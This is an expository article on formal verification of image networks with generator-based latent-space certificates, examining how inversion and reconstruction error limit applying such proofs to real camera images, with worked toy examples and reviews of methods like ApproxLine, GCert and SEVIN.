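# Encoder and inversion error when latent-space certificates are applied to real images

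## What a latent-space certificate proves, and about which images

Neural network verification proves statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in a given set. Most proofs about image networks concern tiny changes to individual pixels. Since about 2020, researchers have also proved statements about changes a person can see, such as a head turning or fog coming in, by using a second network, a generator, to produce the images. The result is called a latent-space certificate. It covers images that the generator produces, but the network under study will receive images from a camera. To apply the certificate to a camera image, one must first find a generated image that matches it, and the match is almost never exact. Whether the certificate applies to the camera image depends on how large the mismatch is and how much mismatch the proof allows for.

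### Proofs over a set of inputs

The usual way to check a network is to run it on many examples and count the errors. This leaves nearly all possible inputs unexamined, since even a small image has more possible versions than any test could run through. A verifier works on the whole set at once. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, survey the methods and write the property to prove as an implication:

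x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is the set of allowed outputs. A classifier, for instance, computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. To prove that it recognises a stop sign in a photograph x₀ and in everything close to x₀, one takes Y to be the score vectors in which "stop sign" leads, and X to be a ball around the photograph:

X = { x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε }

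The norm ‖·‖ measures the distance between two images. Under the maximum norm, a common choice, X contains every image in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε.

Verifiers have become good at problems of this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. But the balls are small. One benchmark, made up of classifiers trained to be easier to verify, uses radii from 1/255 to 8/255, where 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale. At 8/255, no pixel changes by more than about 3 percent of its range, yet one network that labels 57 percent of its test images correctly has proofs for only 35 percent.

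A pixel ball also does not fit most of the ways camera images vary. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (Wu, Tagomori and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a street sign under varying amounts of snow, a set of images that no simple formula describes. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) mentions lighting and skid marks for a camera on an aircraft. Enlarging ε does not solve this. If the edge of a white line shifts sideways by one pixel, some pixels change from nearly black to nearly white, so a ball that contains the shifted image needs a radius close to the full brightness range. Such a ball also contains nearly every other image, so no useful classifier could be certified on it.

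A few visible changes, such as rotation, translation, occlusion and brightness, have formulas defined directly on the pixels, and *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (2021) lists earlier verification work on them. Facial expression and weather have no such formula. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces the camera with a learned model during verification, on the grounds that cameras lack analytical models.

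### Generators and their latent spaces

A generator is a network G that turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). The space of codes is called the latent space, and it may have four dimensions or several hundred. Nearby codes give similar images, and in a well-behaved latent space certain directions correspond to changes a person could name. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) uses directions for weather, artistic style and the opening or closing of eyes. A set of images too complex to describe pixel by pixel can therefore have a simple description as a set of codes, such as a line segment, a box or a ball.

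A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This training produces a map from codes to images, but no map from images back to codes.

A variational autoencoder trains two networks together. The encoder takes an image and returns the mean and spread of a distribution over codes, and the decoder, which is the generator, turns a code back into an image. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that the generators in variational autoencoders and GANs are similar networks that differ mainly in how they are trained. In practice, an autoencoder gives a code for a photograph directly, whereas a GAN needs a separate search or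 a separately trained encoder. Finding such a code is called inversion.

Some generators also take inputs with a physical meaning. A conditional GAN for a braking system might take the distance to the car ahead, plus a few free numbers that account for everything else in the scene. In a proof, all of these are inputs to G, and z can stand for the whole list.

### Joining the generator to the network

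The output of G has the same format as the input of f, so the two can run in sequence as a single network that takes a code and returns a decision. A verifier needs no new theory to handle this network. Given a set C of codes and a set Y of allowed outputs, it tries to prove that f(G(z)) is in Y for every code z in C. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) explains why this proof can be done in steps. If every code in C leads to an image in some set B, and every image in B leads to an output in Y, then every code in C leads to an output in Y. The same reasoning applies to each layer inside G and f, so a verifier can start from C and compute one set per layer, making sure that each set contains everything the layer could produce from the previous one.

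In a toy example, the generator has one input z between −1 and 1 and outputs two pixels, p = max(z, 0) and q = max(−z, 0). The classifier's margin, the lead of the correct class over its best competitor, is 1.5 − p − q. The simplest verifier tracks only the range of each number. It finds that p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so the margin could be as low as −0.5, and it cannot prove that the classifier is always correct. But the margin reaches −0.5 only if p = q = 1, and the generator never makes that image because at least one pixel is always zero. If the verifier splits the interval at z = 0 and treats the halves separately, one pixel is fixed at zero in each half. The margin is then at least 0.5 in both halves, which proves that the classifier is correct for every z. The strongest current verifiers do much the same on a much larger scale, with tighter bounds and many thousands of splits.

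What comes out is the latent-space certificate:

for every z ∈ C: f(G(z)) ∈ Y

C is the certified region, and G(C) is the set of images G(z) for z in C. The certificate is equivalent to saying that f gives an allowed output on every image in G(C). It quantifies only over codes, and does not refer to photographs or to how often the images in G(C) occur in the world. In the toy case, the classifier gets the image p = q = 0.9 wrong, with a margin of −0.3, but this does not contradict the certificate because the image is outside G(C).

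In an early real example, Mirman and colleagues took a photograph of a head and its mirror image, encoded both with an autoencoder to get codes e₁ and e₂, and let C be the straight segment between the codes. Decoding points along the segment gives the head at intermediate angles, and the property was that a baldness detector's output stays the same along the whole segment. The segment has to run through latent space because averaging the two photographs pixel by pixel would give a blur with two faces. However, the certificate applies to the decoder's renderings, and even at the ends of the segment, the renderings of e₁ and e₂ only resemble the original photographs.

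Their method can also bound the share of a segment on which a property holds, when it does not hold everywhere. A result of 95 percent would mean that the property holds for 95 percent of the codes on the segment, with all codes weighted equally. It would not imply that the property holds for 95 percent of photographs of turning heads.

For controllers, the change from real images to generated ones is easiest to see in the wording of the requirement. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, start from the requirement that whenever a car is five metres ahead, the network should report a car at five metres. Nobody knows how to write down the set of all images with a car five metres ahead, so they replace it with the set of all images that one particular conditional GAN can produce for that distance, which is precisely defined.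 They say that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, but they defend the replacement because it allows analysis beyond simulation and testing. Their defence seems right within that limit, since the certificate covers all the latent codes and a simulation tries only some.

Problems of this type are now standard, and three of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe join a generator to another network. The one for cars takes five inputs (a distance and four free numbers), and its joined networks have up to 68 million parameters. Size is an obstacle to verification, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, add that GANs reproduce complex scenes poorly. Their world model, a network that learns how a scene and its images develop, reproduces unseen frames more faithfully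 than GANs with up to 130 times as many parameters. With it they settled over 80 percent of the starting conditions in a colour version of an emergency braking problem, for which no earlier verification results existed. A better generator brings G(C) closer to the camera's images, but the certificate still applies only to G(C).

### Why a photograph almost never lies in the range

The range of a generator is the set of images it can produce from any code, and G(C) is part of it. Photographs almost never fall inside the range, because a code has fewer dimensions than an image. If a photograph did fall inside, it would be enough to find its code and check that the code belongs to C.

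An image with n pixels is a point in n-dimensional space, with one dimension for each pixel's brightness. In the toy case, n is 2 and the generated images form an L along two edges of a square, so they cover none of its area. The aircraft images that Katz and colleagues used measure 8 by 16 pixels, so they are points in 128 dimensions, but the generator G makes them from only four inputs. To reproduce a given photograph x exactly, the inputs z must satisfy G(z) = x, which is 128 equations in four unknowns. Adjusting the inputs can perhaps satisfy four of the equations, but the other 124 would hold only by luck.

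A generator built from linear layers and rectifiers (units that replace negative values with zero) divides its latent space into finitely many pieces and acts on each piece as a linear map plus a constant. Its range is therefore made of finitely many flat patches, each with at most four dimensions. Arjovsky and Bottou prove a more general result for networks made of linear layers and the usual activation functions. When such a network has fewer inputs than pixels, its range has measure zero, meaning it has no volume. This result depends on the network structure, because having few inputs does not by itself guarantee a range with zero volume. Peano's curve, for example, is a continuous path with a single parameter that fills an entire square.

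If an image that the generator produces picks up a little sensor noise, independent and equally strong in every pixel, then on average only 4/128 of the noise's energy, about 3 percent, points along the sheet, where a change of code could match it. The rest points away from the sheet, and the probability that the noisy image lands exactly on the sheet is zero.

Real cameras round brightness to whole steps, which makes volume a slightly artificial measure, but counting gives the same conclusion. Four inputs stored as 32-bit numbers allow at most 2¹²⁸ codes, while 128 pixels with 256 grey levels allow 2¹⁰²⁴ images.

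Real images are also a tiny fraction of all possible images and may lie on a thin surface of their own. Training is supposed to lay the generator's surface on top of it, but the two may still barely overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if two thin surfaces each receive an arbitrarily small random shift, then with probability one their overlap has negligible size on either surface. If the real images occupy fewer than 124 of the 128 dimensions, the surfaces will typically not meet at all. Training is not a random shift, however, so the theorem alone does not rule out a larger overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou also trained a GAN for 1, 10 and 25 passes over its data, froze the generator each time, and trained a fresh discriminator against it. The discriminator quickly reached 100 percent accuracy, even after 25 passes, when the samples looked remarkably good, so the generated images still differed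 from the real ones in a way that a network could easily detect.

None of this establishes how far a photograph is from the surface. A surface without volume can still pass very close to every photograph of interest, just as a long thread wound tightly enough comes near every point in a box. Katz and colleagues think it unlikely that their generator exactly reproduces even its own training images, and they measure the error.

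### Sound and complete, relative to the generated set

The terms "sound" and "complete" can make a certificate seem to cover more than it does. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". It is complete, as Liu and colleagues define the term, if it never returns "unknown" and its "violated" verdicts are always correct. The crude range-tracking method from the toy case is sound but incomplete, because it failed to confirm a true property. Adding the split settled that case.

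Both definitions refer to the property the user specified, which for a latent-space certificate concerns f(G(z)) for z in C. When Yuan and colleagues describe their certification under changes of weather and style as complete, they mean that the method settles every such question about the generated images, not that those images include every kind of weather.

A verdict of "violated" needs care for the same reason. The verifier returns a code whose image f misclassifies, and that image may be a convincing street sign or an unrealistic smear. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at the image because it can reveal a fault in the classifier or a region where the generator had too little training. A verdict of "holds" comes with no image to look at, so a poor generator is harder to notice.

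Soundness is also a property of the algorithm, and the program that implements it can have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong answer or left out a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, while an early prototype did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Rounding is a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume that networks compute with exact real numbers, and no deployed network does. Ladner and colleagues describe a new rule for such cases, under which a counterexample whose output misses the required value by up to 0.0001 still earns its tool full points but can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

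## The argument from the proof to a real image, premise by premise

Anyone who applies a latent-space certificate to a camera image x relies on a short argument, usually without writing it down:

1. For every code z in C, f(G(z)) is in Y.
2. The image x equals G(z) for some code z in C.
3. Therefore f(x) is in Y.

The argument is valid because f always gives the same output for the same image. The verifier proves premise 1. It doesn't check premise 2, an empirical claim about a camera, a scene and a generator, because it receives no photograph. If grease gets on the lens after the proof, premise 2 can become false for every later image, but running the verifier again would return the same verdict.

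Taken literally, premise 2 is false for nearly every photograph, because photographs almost never lie in the generator's range. People who rely on it presumably mean something looser, namely that x is so close to some G(z) that f treats the two alike. That may well be true, but "close" needs a number, and the number has to appear in both premises:

1′. For every z in C and every image x with ‖x − G(z)‖ ≤ δ, f(x) is in Y.

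2′. The image x lies within δ of G(z) for some z in C.

Premise 2′ is still empirical, but finding one code in C with a measured residual of at most δ is now enough to establish it for a given image. Premise 1′ is now the difficult one to establish, because it covers images that vary in every pixel and not only along the generator's surface. One way to get from 1 to 1′ is to bound how fast the margin can shrink as the image changes.

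### When the photograph is already in hand

Checking premise 2 for a photograph requires the photograph, and anyone who has it can run f on it. That takes one forward pass, gives the exact output and assumes nothing about the generator. For a single image on disk, the argument is therefore an needlessly indirect way to predict f's output, so any practical value of the certificate must come from other uses.

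A certificate can be useful for images that nobody has taken yet. Suppose the photograph shows a street on a clear day and C covers the same street in thickening fog. Nobody can run f on a foggy photograph that doesn't exist yet, or invert it, so premise 2 is a prediction for exactly the images that make the certificate useful. A small residual on the clear photograph is some indirect evidence for that prediction, but a generator may render clear streets well and fog badly.

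The certificate can also help show whether f's answer is correct, which running f alone does not. If the codes have a known meaning, premise 2 supplies the correct answer. In the braking problem, suppose a camera image equals G(z) for a code whose distance input is five metres. The car ahead is then five metres away, provided that the generator draws distances accurately, and the certificate guarantees that f's estimate is roughly five metres. Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) define correctness this way in *Generate and Verify* for networks that estimate a quantity. They compare the network's estimates with the meaning of the codes, over every image that a generator produces from an interval of its latent space. They call this global correctness because it does not start from any particular photograph. An image has to be inverted only when such a certificate is applied to it.

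### Three jobs for inversion

Papers on latent-space verification use inversion for different purposes, and an error that ruins one of them can be harmless in another.

The most common reason to find a code for a real image is to fix the anchor image of a local certificate. The user takes a photograph x₀, finds a code z₀ for it, and draws C around z₀, for instance as a segment in the direction of more fog. The search happens once, before the proof, so it can be slow and careful. If the image generated from z₀ shows a slightly different street, the verifier will prove a true statement about fog on that other street, and no later step would reveal the substitution.

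Inversion can also test whether the proof covers a new image. In this case, C is fixed before the image arrives from the camera. The user finds the image's code and relies on f only if the code is in C. The user can compute f(x) without this test, but the test is supposed to show that the answer is trustworthy. *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* describes such a test for a classifier that detects eyeglasses. If the proof covers faces turned by less than 30 degrees, the user runs an encoder that extracts the angle, then uses the angle to decide whether to use the classifier.

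AuditAI, the system the paper goes on to build, shows how such a test can go wrong even with a perfect encoder. Its proofs start from the encoder's output and skip image generation, so the residual does not affect them. Each proof covers an interval of width 2ε around the code of one training image, in one latent dimension. For the user's specification sheet, the paper suggests merging these intervals into one by averaging the lower ends and subtracting a standard deviation, then averaging the upper ends and adding a standard deviation. Suppose two training images have codes 0 and 10, and ε is 1. The proofs cover −1 to 1 and 9 to 11. The lower ends average 4, the upper ends average 6 and the standard deviation is 5, so the sheet gives the range as −1 to 11. A new image with code 5 passes the test although no proof covers it. The paper gives this formula only as an example, and listing the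 intervals separately would avoid the problem in that dimension. The test would still ignore the other latent dimensions, which each proof holds fixed at the values of its own training image.

The remaining purpose is to measure coverage over a dataset. A researcher inverts a few thousand photographs not used in training and reports the share that lie within a stated distance of G(C). The result supports a claim about the camera's images in general, but not about any single image. Any code in C that the search finds puts an upper limit on the distance from the photograph to G(C), so a poor search can make coverage look lower than it is, but never higher. A test that only checks whether a new image's code is in C lacks this guarantee, as a small example shows.

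### Certified codes and wrong answers

Take images with two pixels and a generator with one input, G(z) = (z, 2z). Its range is a straight line through the origin. Let C be the interval [0, 0.5], and let the classifier compute the score

s(x) = 1 + x₁ − x₂

and answer "class A" if the score is positive. On a generated image the score is 1 + z − 2z = 1 − z, which is at least 0.5 everywhere on C. Premise 1 therefore holds with room to spare. Assume that A is the correct answer for all the images below.

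The best code for an image x is the one that minimises (x₁ − z)² + (x₂ − 2z)². Setting the derivative to zero gives z = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. For four real images, this leads to the following values:

| Real image | Best code | Residual | Score of the reconstruction | Score of the real image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (0.2, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.224 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| b = (−0.3, 1.0) | 0.34 | 0.716 | 0.66 | −0.30 |
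| c = (0.98, 0.36) | 0.34 | 0.716 | 0.66 | 1.62 |
| d = (0.55, 1.1) | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Images a and b both have codes well inside C, but the classifier gets image a right and image b wrong. The code of b doesn't reveal the error, and b's reconstruction has a higher score than a's. This is because finding the best code discards any displacement perpendicular to the generator's line. All the images on the perpendicular through (0.34, 0.68) share the code 0.34, but their scores range from very negative to very positive. Image c lies on the same perpendicular, as far from the line as b but on the opposite side, and the classifier is more confident about it than about any generated image in C.

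So we cannot determine whether f is right from the code alone, and adding the size of the residual is not always enough either. It is enough when the residual is sufficiently small. The score reaches zero at a distance of 0.49 from (0.34, 0.68) in the direction of b, so every image with the code 0.34 and a residual below 0.49 is in class A.

Images a, b and c fail premise 2 because of representation error. Their codes are the best available, but the generator's line does not pass through the images. Fixing this would require a different generator or one with more inputs.

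Search error occurs when the search method fails to find the best code. Suppose a search for the code of a stops early and returns 0.1. The reconstruction is (0.1, 0.2) and the residual is 0.707, of which 0.224 is representation error and 0.483 is search error. The split is easy to compute here because a formula gives the best code. A real generator has no such formula, so the user sees only the total. A residual of 0.707 might mean that the generator cannot produce the image, or that it can and the search missed it. The first case calls for a better generator and the second for a longer search.

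Premise 2 can also fail because the code lies outside C, as happens with image d. The generator reproduces d perfectly, but only from the code 0.55, and the proof covers codes only up to 0.5. Checking whether the code is in C therefore counts a and b as covered but not d. Yet d is 0.112 from (0.5, 1.0), the nearest image in G(C), and that is half the distance from a to its reconstruction. The relevant quantity is the distance from the photograph to G(C), and checking the code is a poor substitute for measuring it.

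The last kind of failure arises when several codes produce one image. The generator in the example gives every image in its range exactly one code, but with G(z) = (|z|, 2|z|), the image (0.2, 0.4) has two, 0.2 and −0.2. If C is still [0, 0.5] and the search returns −0.2, the user will wrongly conclude that the image is not covered, because premise 2 requires only that some code in C produce it. This false alarm does little harm. The problem is more serious when the image serves as an anchor and the user wants to certify a change of "up to 0.1 more" in z. Starting from 0.2, the pixels rise towards (0.3, 0.6), while starting from −0.2 they fall towards (0.1, 0.2), so the same photograph and instruction can lead to certificates about different sets of images.

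Where codes have labels, an image with two codes could also have two labels, say five metres and ten metres. A successful proof rules out some of these cases. If f provably outputs "about five" on all of G(C₁) and "about ten" on all of G(C₂), no image can belong to both sets, because f gives only one output per image. But a photograph slightly off the generator's surface can still be close to both sets.

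### ApproxLine and the turning head

Mirman and colleagues proved their result about a turning head with a verifier called ApproxLine, and its definitions show where the photograph is used. The images are 64-by-64-pixel colour portraits of celebrities. Each consists of 12,288 numbers, which the autoencoders compress to 32 or 64. A separate network f has one output for each of 40 attributes, such as "bald" or "young", and an attribute counts as present if its output is positive.

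Let x₀ be the portrait, e₁ = E(x₀) its code and e₂ the code of its mirror image. For attribute i, Mirman and colleagues bound the share of codes z on the segment from e₁ to e₂ for which

sign fᵢ(G(z)) = t, where t = sign fᵢ(G(e₁)).

This share is called attribute consistency. The reference answer t is the detector's answer on the reconstruction G(e₁). The detector never runs on the portrait x₀, which is only an input to the encoder. Suppose the detector would find a beard in the portrait but misses it in a slightly blurred reconstruction. Then t is "no beard", and a consistency of 100 percent would prove that the detector keeps answering "no beard", even though it would find a beard in the portrait itself.

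For the turning head, Mirman and colleagues proved that 32 of the 40 attributes stay the same along the entire segment. The other eight changed somewhere along it, so the shortfall did not come from imprecision in the verifier. They also added a moustache to one face, using a latent direction computed from 80,000 training images, and proved that 30 attributes were unaffected. The "no beard" attribute was not among them, and they bounded the share of the segment on which it stayed correct between 0.83522 and 0.83528.

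The moustache test takes its reference answer from the dataset's label for the portrait, which is better than taking it from the reconstruction because a detector error on the reconstruction now lowers the score. But the detector still runs only on decoded images. The gap between the two bounds, 0.00006, measures how precisely ApproxLine computed the share of codes, and neither bound accounts for reconstruction error. Before applying the figure to photographs of the man growing a moustache, one would need to know how often the detector gives different answers for a photograph and its reconstruction. Even a 1% disagreement rate would be over a hundred times larger than the gap between the bounds.

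None of this is an error in the proof. Mirman and colleagues list several things one might check: a generator against a trusted detector, a detector against a trusted generator, or the consistency of the two when one trusts neither. None of these checks requires a photograph to lie in the generator's range. The step to real images comes from the paper's motivation, that a system's safety can depend on how it behaves under visible changes.

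The published version, *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021), renames the verifier GenProve. Its abstract describes the certified changes as semantic transformations of generative models, which is accurate but easy to mistake for a stronger claim. Hanspal (2023) later objected, in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM Based Specifications*, that reconstruction quality affects the outcome of verification in such set-ups.

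### GCert and the inverse of a generator

In GCert, the method that Yuan and colleagues developed for weather, style and facial changes, inversion has a line of the algorithm to itself:

z = G⁻¹(x)

Yuan and colleagues define a change to an image x by moving from its latent point z in some direction, and a footnote calls the mapping from x to z "straightforward". A code is often easy to compute, since an encoder returns one for any image in a single pass, but the inverse of G exists only on the range of G. For a photograph outside that range, any routine used in place of G⁻¹ returns the code of a different image, and the program continues without an error message.

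The property that GCert certifies is that f(x) = f(x′) for every changed version x′ of x. Write v for the direction of the change and t for its amount, so that x′ = G(z + tv). The reasoning then goes as follows:

1. The verifier proves that f assigns the same class to G(z + tv) for every t from 0 to some limit T.
2. At t = 0 the image is G(z), so f(G(z)) = f(x′) for every x′.
3. Since z = G⁻¹(x), the image G(z) is x, so f(x) = f(x′).

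Only step 3 requires x to be in the generator's range. Steps 1 and 2 deal only with generated images and hold for any z. Yuan and colleagues base their method on two properties of latent spaces, independence (a direction changes only one feature) and continuity. Both properties describe how the generated image changes as the code moves, so neither can support step 3, which depends on where the code starts.

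Part of step 3 can be repaired by running f on the photograph x and its reconstruction G(z) and comparing the classes. If f(x) = f(G(z)), then f(x) = f(x′) follows for every x′ on the segment, even though x and G(z) are different images. The check takes two forward passes, and there seems to be no good reason to leave it out. It would also work for ApproxLine.

The check cannot justify the assumption that x′ shows what the camera would see if the change took place. The images G(z + tv) are foggy versions of the reconstruction. A foggy photograph of the real street will contain the parked bicycle that the reconstruction lost, and f may respond differently to a bicycle in fog than to one in sunshine.

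The two-pixel example, with G(z) = (z, 2z), shows this if C is extended to [0, 0.9], where the score 1 − z is still at least 0.1, and image a is the anchor. The classifier puts both a and its reconstruction in class A, so the check succeeds. Suppose the scene then changes so that the real image moves in the generator's own direction, from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.7, 1.9). The generated image moves from code 0.4 to code 0.9 and stays in class A throughout, as the certificate guarantees. The real image starts with a score of 0.3, leaves class A at (0.5, 1.5) and ends with a score of −0.2. Its residual stays at 0.224, which the classifier's margin is large enough to absorb at the anchor but not further along the segment.

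A generator that takes the photograph as input can carry over details such as the bicycle, which makes the assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Verifiers from 2025 and 2026

Recent verifiers still need premise 2, and their papers differ mostly in how openly they state it. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) includes it in the problem statement. The user supplies a classifier, an image with its correct label and a generator-defined set around the image "that captures a real-world distribution shift", and the task is to verify that the classifier gives the correct label on the whole set. The technical work deals with the curved activation functions that image generators use in their last layer, which many verifiers have no good method for handling. Because the problem assumes that the set captures the shift, a solution does not test that assumption.

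Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, write the assumption down. Their system, SEVIN, verifies steering controllers on camera images from a driving simulator. It encodes the images with a variational autoencoder, groups the codes by steering action and draws a convex region around each group. Then it verifies the decoder and the controller as one network. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that

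‖f(G(E(x))) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

for the images in their dataset, and aim for an ε of about one percent of the controller's output. This is a sensible form for the assumption. It compares what the controller does on an image and on its reconstruction, which is what the argument needs, and ignores pixel differences that do not affect steering. It is also easy to measure.

The main theorem equates the minimum of f over the decoded images G(C) with the minimum of f(G(z)) over the codes in C, which is true by substitution. The end of the proof restates the result with the set of real images in place of G(C), but omits the ε from the assumption. With ε included, the conclusion would be that f(x) lies within ε of the proved range for any real image x whose code is in C and for which the assumption holds. This would widen the range only slightly. In one of the paper's examples, the steering values run from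 0.02 to 0.20, so one percent of the largest value is 0.002. It is harder to establish whether the one percent bound still holds on a road that was not in the autoencoder's training data.

The restated result has a second oddity. As written, the formula covers only those real images in the dataset for which the controller's output already lies in the allowed range. The conclusion is true of these images by definition, so no verifier is needed. The proof can add information only about images outside the dataset, where no measurements support the assumption about ε.

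SEVIN's regions are also likely to leave out many real images. Parameshwaran and Wang build each region from codes within two standard deviations of the group's mean, and they say that it under-approximates the group. Two standard deviations cover 95 percent of a normal distribution in one dimension, but less in the eight dimensions of their latent space. If the codes are normally distributed with equal spread in all eight, about 14 percent fall within the limit when it applies to straight-line distance from the mean, as in their formula, and about 69 percent when it applies to each coordinate separately. They then enlarge the region slightly, by 0.05 in their example, to allow for edge cases. Even with perfect reconstructions, a sizeable share of the images that belong to a steering action could have codes outside its certified region.

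Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, build an allowance for mismatch into the certificate. They study models that turn images and texts into vectors in a shared space and classify an image by finding the class description with the closest vector. To certify a change of shape, they take a photograph's vector and rotate it in a direction given by two texts, such as "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". In one example, the classification stays "gyoza" until the rotation is 77 percent complete, then changes to "samosa".

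The rotation starts from the photograph's own vector, which the model's image encoder already computes in normal use. There is no generator to invert, so the anchor matches exactly. The mismatch comes after the rotation, because a rotated vector need not be the vector of any photograph of a triangular dumpling. Yang and colleagues therefore introduce a budget δ for the distance between the rotated vector and the vector of a real image with the same change. They prove that the answer is stable within that distance wherever the leading class is far enough ahead. This proves premise 1′ in the shared space. Premise 2′ would require measuring how large δ is for real photographs, which they describe as beyond the scope of their work because it would need extra annotation and calibration. Instead, they try a range of values for δ, and the share of the rotation they can certify shrinks as δ grows.

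In one application the reconstruction problem does not arise, because the network under study receives reconstructions in deployment. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, study wireless systems that save bandwidth by sending a short code in place of the full data. An encoder produces the code, a decoder reconstructs the data from it, and a task model uses the reconstruction. An attacker may tamper with the code in transit. Le and colleagues verified the encoder, decoder and task model together and obtained guarantees for 44 percent of 600 properties. If the decoder loses a detail, the deployed task model never receives that detail either, so the proof applies to the same input that the real system uses.

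## How a latent code is found for a real image, and why the search fails

Most research on finding a latent code for a photograph x comes from photo editing, where the code lets the user change a person's age or smile. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the methods into three families. Optimisation adjusts a code step by step until the generated image matches the photograph. A learned encoder computes a code in a single pass. Hybrid methods run an encoder, then improve its code by optimisation.

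### Adjusting a code step by step

Optimisation needs a number that measures how badly a code fits. A typical choice is

J(z) = ‖G(z) − x‖² + λ‖φ(G(z)) − φ(x)‖² + μ‖z‖²

The first term compares the two images pixel by pixel. The second compares them through φ, the internal activations of a network trained to recognise objects, and is small when the images have similar edges, textures and parts, even if these are a pixel or two out of place. The third term discourages implausible codes. Generators are usually trained on codes drawn from a normal distribution around zero, so a code far outside that distribution may produce a strange image. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

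The search then runs as a loop:

1. Draw a random starting code z.
2. Generate G(z) and compute J(z).
3. Compute the gradient of J with respect to z by working backwards through G, whose weights stay fixed.
4. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers J, and return to step 2 until J stops falling.
5. Restart from other random codes and keep the best result.

To establish premise 2′, that x lies within δ of G(z) for some z in C, a user has to adapt this loop. The search must end inside C, which the user can enforce by moving z to the nearest point of C after every step. The final residual must also be measured in the same norm as δ. The code with the lowest J does not always have the smallest residual.

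Restarts are necessary because the loop can stop at a code that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. This can happen with the two-pixel generator p = max(z, 0) and q = max(−z, 0), whose images form an L, and a photograph with p = 0.6 and q = 0.2. The best code is 0.6, with a residual of 0.2. If the search starts at z = −0.5, the generated p is zero and small changes in z leave it at zero, so the loop adjusts only q. It stops at z = −0.2 with a residual of 0.6, of which 0.4 is search error. If starting codes are drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1, half of all runs end there, and the chance that ten runs all do is about one in a thousand. For a trained generator, nobody knows what share of starting codes leads to the best one, or therefore how many restarts are enough.

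Gradient descent can fail to find the best code even for a small trained generator. Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019), in *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, trained a GAN with 20 inputs on handwritten digits, added noise to digits it had generated, and ran gradient descent for up to 10,000 steps. The search missed the best code in almost every case. Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020), in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?*, used a similar GAN and 512 generated digits without noise. Each digit has an exact code, so the representation error is zero, yet in many runs gradient descent did not reproduce the digit at all.

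The search is harder for deeper GANs. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports that gradient descent can invert GANs with five layers. On 100 images generated by a 15-layer GAN, however, gradient descent recovered neither the codes nor the images accurately.

### Training a network to find the code

An encoder E replaces the loop with one forward pass. Its training can use two losses:

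code loss: ‖E(G(z)) − z‖, averaged over random codes z
image loss: ‖G(E(x)) − x‖, averaged over real photographs x

The generator supplies unlimited images with known codes for training with the code loss, but these images all lie in the generator's range, and photographs do not. For the generator G(z) = (z, 2z), the encoders E(x) = x₁, E(x) = x₂/2 and E(x) = (x₁ + 2x₂)/5 all recover the code of every generated image exactly, so their code loss is zero. For the photograph (0.2, 0.9), they return 0.2, 0.45 and 0.4, with residuals of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.224. Only the last encoder finds the code with the smallest possible residual, but training on generated images would not favour it over the others.

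In *InvGAN*, Ghosh, Zietlow and colleagues describe this problem as extrapolation. An encoder trained only on generated images gets no training signal from real ones, and the codes it assigns to real images may be distributed differently from those on which the generator trained. Adding the image loss helps because that loss is computed on real photographs. The variational autoencoders that Mirman and colleagues and SEVIN use have an advantage here, because their encoders train on real images from the start. But such an encoder will still extrapolate if the camera moves to a city that was not in the training data.

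An encoder also uses one set of weights for all images, so its code for any particular photograph is usually a compromise. Xia and colleagues note that encoders for faces sometimes return a different-looking person. A hybrid method reduces this error by starting the loop at E(x) instead of at a random code. In the L-shaped example, the encoder only has to get the sign of z right, and gradient descent then finds its value. Bau and colleagues found only a slight gain on their 15-layer GAN. They got better starting codes by training a small encoder for each layer and joining them, but the resulting images still differed visibly from the originals.

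Older results on portraits show how much accuracy is lost for speed. Ghosh and colleagues list average errors per colour value of about 23 percent of the brightness range for an encoder alone, 5 percent for optimisation, and 6 percent for a hybrid that took 100 seconds per image. Their own system, in which they trained the encoder and generator together, had an error of 13 percent and took 0.002 seconds. The comparison is rough because they converted some of the figures from squared errors.

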